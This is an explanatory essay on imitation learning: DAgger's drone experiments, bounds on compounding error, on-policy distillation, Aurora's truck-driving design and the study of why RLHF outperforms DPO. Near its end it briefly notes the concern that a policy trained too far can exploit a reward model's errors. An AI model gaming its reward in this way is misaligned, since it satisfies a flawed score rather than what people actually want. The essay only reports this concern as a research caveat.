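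Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, tested the method outside simulation by flying a small quadrotor among trees with a single camera. It moved forward at a fixed speed while the policy controlled its sideways movement. A human pilot turns away from trees early, so the first recordings had no examples of the hard turns a drone needs when it is already too close. In indoor tests among plastic trees, the pilot had to intervene less often after each round of training, and not at all after the third.

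In a park with about one tree per 12-by-12-meter square, the drone flew about 50 meters between failures under the final policy, while the pilot had flown more than 220 meters without one. In a forest with about one tree per 3-by-3-meter square, the drone managed about 40 meters and the pilot about 80. The drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometers of flight. In the park, 29 percent of failures involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow view, and 32 percent involved branches, leaves and other hard-to-see things. More labels can't add information that the camera doesn't capture. In the forest, the second policy was slightly worse than the first, and the third was much better. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a good policy somewhere in the sequence but not steady progress.

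The learned policy also flew 100 meters without a crash in a separate test area. But *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control*, a 2016 follow-up from the same group, says a major limitation of the method is that it does not carry over smoothly to new environments.

### What the expert has to put up with

The forest flights showed how awkward DAgger can be for a human expert. After the first round, the pilot moved a joystick that no longer controlled the drone. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but had trouble judging how sharply without seeing it respond, and often turned too hard. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would have sent the drone. The pilot also struggled to react in time to a drone that might suddenly veer toward a tree, so the researchers let the pilot label the recorded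 video at a third of normal speed.

DAgger also has to run policies that are not yet good, and a drone running one flies into trees, so the pilot could take over or force a landing. These interventions keep the most dangerous situations out of the data, and DAgger's guarantee then holds only if the program can learn a policy that never enters them.

Another weakness of DAgger is that it treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. It could learn to drive straight off a cliff, because an expert who has already gone over the edge just holds the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. To address this, Ross and Bagnell introduced AggreVaTe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). AggreVaTe tries an action, lets the expert finish the task, and learns from how well the rest of the run goes.

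### Which problems need an expert on call

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids some of this trouble because its planner accounts for where its own path will lead. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), which Bagnell co-wrote, puts IRL, cloning and DAgger into one framework. It extends feature matching and its guarantee of equal reward to moments, which are averages of any quantity over a policy's behavior. The methods differ in which moments they match and where they measure them. In the table, e is the error in matching, T the number of steps, and H roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake.

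| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Worst-case gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along whole runs | A simulator or the real environment | order of eT | Maximum margin planning, LEARCH, maximum entropy IRL |
| Long-run values of actions, in the expert's situations | Nothing | order of eT² | Behavioral cloning |
| Long-run values of actions, in the learner's situations | The environment and an expert to query | order of eHT | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

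Matching rewards has the tightest bound and doesn't require an expert the learner can query, but the learner has to search over whole runs. With two actions and 100 steps, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ runs, whereas the other methods choose between two actions 100 times. When the learner can't recover from a mistake, even a small rate of wrong actions in a single situation can produce a quadratic loss for any of the methods.

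In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, including Bagnell and Ziebart, asked how often compounding error arises in practice. Most of the group worked at Aurora. Their example is a car approaching a yellow light. In recorded driving, a car that was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a cloned policy learns to repeat its last action and keeps braking once it has braked by mistake.

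Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and cloning works if there is enough data. In the hard regime, the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy and the learner reaches situations the expert never visits, so errors compound unless the expert is available to label those situations. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the learner can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every situation the learner will reach. A simulator can show where the learner tends to go, and the program can give more weight to demonstrations from those places without asking for new labels. They speculate that many real problems are of this kind.

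The standard benchmarks that researchers had used to test remedies for compounding error turned out to be in the easy regime, where errors hardly compound. With 25 demonstrations, plain behavioral cloning scored 4,605 on a simulated running task, compared with the expert's 4,487, and 5,349 on a walking task, compared with the expert's 5,496.

### A challenge to the quadratic bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and showed that for many learners cloning need not have quadratic error. The 2010 bound starts from the share of steps with an error and assumes the worst about how the errors are spread across runs. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any error. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner stays on the expert's path until their first disagreement, so the share of runs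 with a disagreement is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the learner's. A run with an error can lose at most its whole reward, so a policy that departs from the expert in 1 percent of runs loses at most 1 percent of the available reward, or one point in a 100-step task worth one point a step.

To keep this share low, the program trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability of all the run's actions together, so the program is fitting whole runs. The bound on the share of faulty runs is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the runs, provided the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. Under these conditions, no interactive method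 can do better in general. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

The 2010 bound still holds, since a policy with a 1 percent error rate per step can fail on every run. The later result shows that a good choice of loss can prevent this when the policy class contains the expert's policy, which is again the easy regime. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger helps. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the task's length, though interaction does not generally help in that case.

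Continuous actions are another difficulty, because a policy that outputs a steering angle, unlike one that presses buttons, is nearly always slightly off from the expert. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert acts smoothly and the physical system damps disturbances. Their result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a simple, smooth policy. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, as can policies trained on more varied demonstrations.

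Cloning nevertheless often works on robots. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the negative results for continuous actions, but note that cloning with suitable neural networks can now learn single complex tasks from a modest number of demonstrations. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) built a policy that looks up similar situations in the demonstrations before it acts. Without further input from an expert, it did 15 to 46 percent better than standard cloning on simulated control and manipulation tasks.

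### Errors in generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Training it to predict human text is therefore a form of behavioral cloning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that errors doom this way of generating text. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, this is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

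LeCun's formula assumes that a learner never recovers from its first mistake, like the car in the ditch, and that every token carries the same risk. Critics reject both assumptions. A model can correct a wrong line in a calculation and still reach the right answer, and many tokens, such as the second half of a word, carry almost no risk. The analysis by Foster and colleagues also counts against the formula, because language models train with the logarithmic loss and use the same parameters for every token. But the analysis applies only in part, since human writers are not deterministic and no model reproduces them exactly.

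Current models provide stronger evidence, because they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula gives even odds of success only if e is below 7 in a million. Models make mistakes far more often than that, so they must be recovering from most of them. But developers also train these models by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, where they can learn to fix their own mistakes, so their success does not show that cloning alone is enough. DAgger gives a learner the same kind of practice, with an expert's labels instead of a reward.

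On-policy distillation is closer still to DAgger. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce text written by a larger "teacher". In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token by the probability it would have given that token. A common penalty is the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, it is zero. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues set out the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), and the company Thinking Machines Lab popularized it in a 2025 post. Both cite DAgger. The method avoids most of the difficulties DAgger caused the drone pilot, since the teacher can grade any text at any speed and a bad draft can't cause a crash. Unlike DAgger,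 it usually trains on the student's latest outputs without keeping all the earlier ones.

A small student often can't represent its teacher's policy exactly, so the 2024 result in favor of cloning does not settle the matter here. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues argue that interaction reduces what the learner has to represent. They cite both DAgger and the work on distillation. Suppose an expert chooses between two equally good roads by some complicated habit. A clone has to learn the habit, while a learner that estimates the value of each action only has to learn that both roads are good. Their algorithm, OVI, builds on the moment-matching framework of 2021. It queries the expert in the learner's own situations and only needs to be able to represent the expert's values. They also prove that this ability is not enough when learning from demonstrations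 alone, because without further assumptions the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of possible situations or the complexity of the expert's policy.

In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and a non-interactive value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of expert queries its guarantee requires grows with at least the fifth power of the number of steps.

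## Language models, self-driving trucks and Bagnell's public remarks, 2017–2026

In July 2024, Aurora published two posts by Bagnell about the Aurora Driver, the system that drives its trucks. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) calls alignment the "buzzword du jour" for an AI doing what we want, and treats it as a problem of getting a truck to drive well. He writes that the core techniques come from maximum entropy IRL and LEARCH. The posts are first-hand evidence of his views, but they also promote a product whose sales depend on people believing it is safe. Neither post discusses catastrophic risk from AI or superintelligence.

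### Proposing and ranking

One part of the Aurora Driver proposes a broad set of maneuvers and another part ranks them. The truck starts on the best one, takes in new sensor data and repeats the process many times a second. The proposer offers only maneuvers that a truck can physically perform. The ranker enforces more complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Bagnell argues that a system that only generates has trouble with requirements like these, and compares it to an image generator that draws hands with the wrong number of fingers.

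The ranker scores each maneuver with a reward learned from expert drivers. Training adjusts the rewards to make the experts' actions as probable as possible, as in the 2008 maximum entropy model. Bagnell compares a maneuver to the next token from a language model, and the surrounding traffic to the prompt.

Aurora's system learns most driving behavior instead of following written rules, and lane changes show why. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), asks whether a driver should take a small gap, and whether a car that slows slightly is making room. No short list of rules answers such questions. But demonstrations of rare dangers, such as a car coming the wrong way on an interstate, may be missing or may show an expert doing the wrong thing. For some of these dangers, Aurora writes fixed rules, which it calls invariants, such as "don't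 depart the roadway". Its staff also label what the truck should do in simulated scenes for which no good demonstration exists.

The rules also help distinguish drivers' goals from their mistakes. People often roll through stop signs, as Urmson points out, so a reward fitted to their driving would favor doing that too. Nothing in the recordings marks this as an error, but the traffic code prohibits it, and Aurora's engineers can build that rule in. The code settles many such questions for driving, but Urmson acknowledges that developers of language models have no equivalent.

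### The truck that stays put at a green light

Suppose a self-driving truck fails to move when the light turns green. In an end-to-end system, a single network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into driving commands. Bagnell (2024) argues in *AI Transparency* that if such a network has no recognizable internal parts, its engineers can only collect more data, retrain it and hope that this fixes the problem. The Aurora Driver makes internal predictions that a person can check, so engineers can find out whether it missed the signal, misread the color, expected another car to run its own red light, or made a bad decision from correct predictions. They can then fix the faulty part and test it.

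Bagnell also claims that checking predictions separately takes exponentially less data. Suppose the truck has to handle 10 kinds of traffic signal, 10 patterns of traffic and 10 kinds of road surface. These make 1,000 combinations, but there are only 30 cases to test if each prediction depends on one of the three factors. The saving shrinks if the factors interact, for example if a tall vehicle hides the signal. Components that work well separately can also perform poorly when combined, as the Crusher team found when it used one planner's costs with another planner. Bagnell says that a company has to verify the complete system as well.

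He concedes that this kind of inspection has limits. A person can say "I thought the light was red" but may not be able to explain why, and Bagnell says we can't expect to look arbitrarily deep into a statistical model either. He calls research that tries to look deeper interesting, and links to work on finding meaningful features inside a large language model. For his purposes, it matters that the checkable predictions come at sensible points. Driving offers many such points, because the state of a light or the speed of a car has a plain meaning and often a legal one. It is harder to say what the equivalent would be for a system that writes essays or gives advice.

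The post reports that Aurora built and extensively tested fully end-to-end systems, but gives no results for them. It does describe one safety test, in which Aurora simulated fatal tractor-trailer collisions that occurred between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that none would have happened if the Aurora Driver had been driving. Aurora ran and judged this simulation itself. The test also covers only crashes that occurred with people driving, and an automated truck could make mistakes that people don't.

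### The end-to-end reply and the driverless record

Alex Kendall, chief executive of the self-driving company Wayve, defends the opposite design in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He thinks it is naive to expect to trace each outcome of a complex intelligent machine to a single cause, and says engineers now have good tools for studying how trained networks reason. He argues that adding hand-written rules to a learned system can give "the worst of both worlds". His main evidence is how quickly Wayve's system adapts. He says it was giving journalists rides in Tokyo four months after it first drove there, in a car model that was also new to it.

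Bagnell and Kendall agree more than their slogans suggest. Bagnell doesn't promise to trace every decision to a single cause, and Kendall grants that more data alone will not make a car safe. They disagree about whether named internal predictions are worth the loss of flexibility. Each has a commercial interest in his own design, and quick adaptation to Tokyo is evidence about flexibility, not about rare crashes. Settling the question would require running both designs on the same routes for long enough to compare their accidents.

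Aurora began driverless commercial trucking on public roads in May 2025. Its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports more than 100,000 driverless miles by early October, with no collisions that the company attributed to the Aurora Driver. The total passed 250,000 in January 2026, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and had reached 440,000 by June, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). That is too little driving to assess the risk of fatal crashes. Large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the expected number in 440,000 miles with ordinary drivers is below 0.01.

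"Driverless" also needs qualifying. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks after the launch, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, and that in July 2026 Paccar still had no plans to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Aurora said in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its next trucks, based on another manufacturer's model, would run without an observer. That summer, Aurora (2026) announced that it had launched these trucks and could put hundreds on the road by the end of the year.

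### Who first learned a reward from preferences?

Bagnell writes in the alignment post that the first approach to learning a reward from preferences, and then making plans to optimize it, came from work on choosing paths over terrain. He says people now often call this technique RLHF. He doesn't name the project, but LittleDog, whose expert compared pairs of terrain samples, fits the description.

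The usual citation for RLHF is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. In its experiments, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. A neural network learned a reward from their choices while reinforcement learning trained a policy to maximize it, and people kept comparing new clips of the policy's latest behavior. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward.

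Both projects learned a score from pairs and then optimized it, but LittleDog's expert judged pieces of ground, whereas the people in the 2017 experiments judged behavior. LittleDog also had a planner with a model of the robot, so it didn't need reinforcement learning, the "RL" in RLHF. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 work, in which a person ranks a robot's attempts at a task.

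An older precedent is a 1989 paper on backgammon, in which Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network on pairs of board positions to give the one an expert had chosen to move into the higher score. The program then played whichever move led to the best-scoring position. It looked only one move ahead, so LittleDog may still have been first if "making plans" means working out a long sequence of actions. On a looser reading, the claim is wrong by about twenty years. The terrain work is an early example of the idea behind RLHF, but that doesn't make it the source of the method that language-model developers adopted. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Bagnell co-wrote, cites Christiano and colleagues for RLHF.

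### Why train a reward model at all?

That paper examines why RLHF works as well as it does. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Yet RLHF, which trains a reward model and then uses it to grade the language model's own outputs, usually gives better results.

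This is puzzling because the extra stage adds no information. The reward model knows about human preferences only what it learned from the comparisons, and some of that gets lost on the way. When the language model writes new answers, the reward model grades them, so no person contributes anything new. DAgger's justification for practice, that learners need to see their own mistakes in order to recover from them, doesn't obviously carry over either. Swamy and colleagues point out that a language model can't take back a token it has written. (It can still write a correction, as current models often do.)

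They first prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end in the same place. Both start from a 1952 model of choice by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the reward. This is the rule that the maximum entropy model applies to routes, with only two routes to choose from. A language model also defines a reward for any answer, namely the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to where it started, DPO adjusts the language model until this reward best explains people's choices.

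If the separate reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards, both methods search that set for the best fit to the same data, so they find the same reward. The two-stage method then looks for the policy with the best balance of reward and entropy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). Since r is already the logarithm of a probability, exp(r) is that probability.

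For example, suppose there are only two answers and people prefer A four times in five. Direct fitting gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The two-stage method learns rewards of log 0.8, or −0.22, and log 0.2, or −1.61. Reinforcement learning then turns these back into 0.8 and 0.2. The proof assumes each stage finds its exact optimum. A second version of the proof covers the term that DPO uses to keep the model near its starting point, as long as the language model can represent the best solution.

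### Same data, different results

To see where practice differs from the theorem, the group tested both methods on writing short summaries of forum posts. They used Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. The reward model was the same network as the policy, with one new layer that output a single score. It started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons.

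The group used DPO as the optimizer for both methods. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The group then trained the language model with DPO on the best and worst summaries, as if a person had compared them. They used GPT-4o to judge the final summaries on 600 posts and repeated the training with three random seeds.

The two-stage version won more often, although the two routes should have tied. In one set of runs, the group trained both methods on varying fractions of the comparisons, and the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every fraction. A round of two-stage training also improved a model already trained with DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons. To check that the policies had not merely learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly,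 the group also scored them on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimize, and the two-stage version still did better.

Swamy and colleagues found problems with five explanations:

- **A model's own outputs are inherently more useful to learn from.** It isn't clear how, since their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data.
- **The two-stage method does better at keeping the policy near its starting point.** Both methods used the same penalty for this in the experiments, and the gap remained.
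- **Extra examples make the optimization easier, even if they contain no new information.** Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped.
- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** The second stage still improved a DPO-trained model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which still needed explaining.

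None of this shows that these factors have no effect, and the group says so.

### Judging and producing

They favor the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, learning what counts as a good path only requires seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without going through walls, while learning a policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn at every junction. A simple rule for judging also narrows the search for a policy, because the search only has to consider policies that do well by some simple rule.

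Bagnell's group had used similar reasoning when it taught robots how to score routes instead of which routes to take. The Aurora Driver, in which one part proposes options and another ranks them, also relies on judgment being easier than generation. However, the truck ranks its options as it drives, whereas RLHF uses the reward model in training.

Although the theorem says that every reward corresponds to a policy, the policy can be harder to learn, because going from a reward to its policy takes planning. A language model chooses each token by how well the text is likely to turn out from there, so its token probabilities already contain the results of that planning. DPO has to learn those results from the comparisons, whereas a separate reward model only has to learn which finished text is better, and reinforcement learning does the planning afterwards. Neural networks tend to need fewer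 examples to learn simple functions, so the reward model can be more accurate even at the same size.

If this explanation is right, the two-stage method's advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The group tested this with two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the method's lead fell to about 1 percent. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To judge by ROUGE-L, a reward model would in effect have to memorize the human summaries, and a system that had memorized them could simply write them out. In this test the second stage gave no improvement, although an extra round of plain DPO helped slightly, which showed that there was still room to improve.

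Another result supports the idea that judging summaries is fairly simple. When the group used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size, and a larger one did no better.

The two tests are good evidence because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But shortening the summaries and changing the standard of quality alter more than the difficulty of judging, and in the two-word test GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, ranked them and judged the results. The experiments also used only one kind of task and models that are small by current standards. The "reinforcement learning" consisted of one batch of new summaries per run. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. They did not test its implications that the advantage should grow on tasks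 that need longer planning, such as work by AI agents, and should vanish with unlimited data.

The result also concerns how well a policy satisfies a learned reward, which may be wrong. Swamy and colleagues mention the persistent concern that a policy trained too far can exploit the reward model's errors. They also note that a single reward may not fit comparisons from many people. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can score A above B, B above C and C above A, however much data the reward model has. For such cases, Swamy and colleagues suggest models that compare two answers directly, without scoring each one separately.
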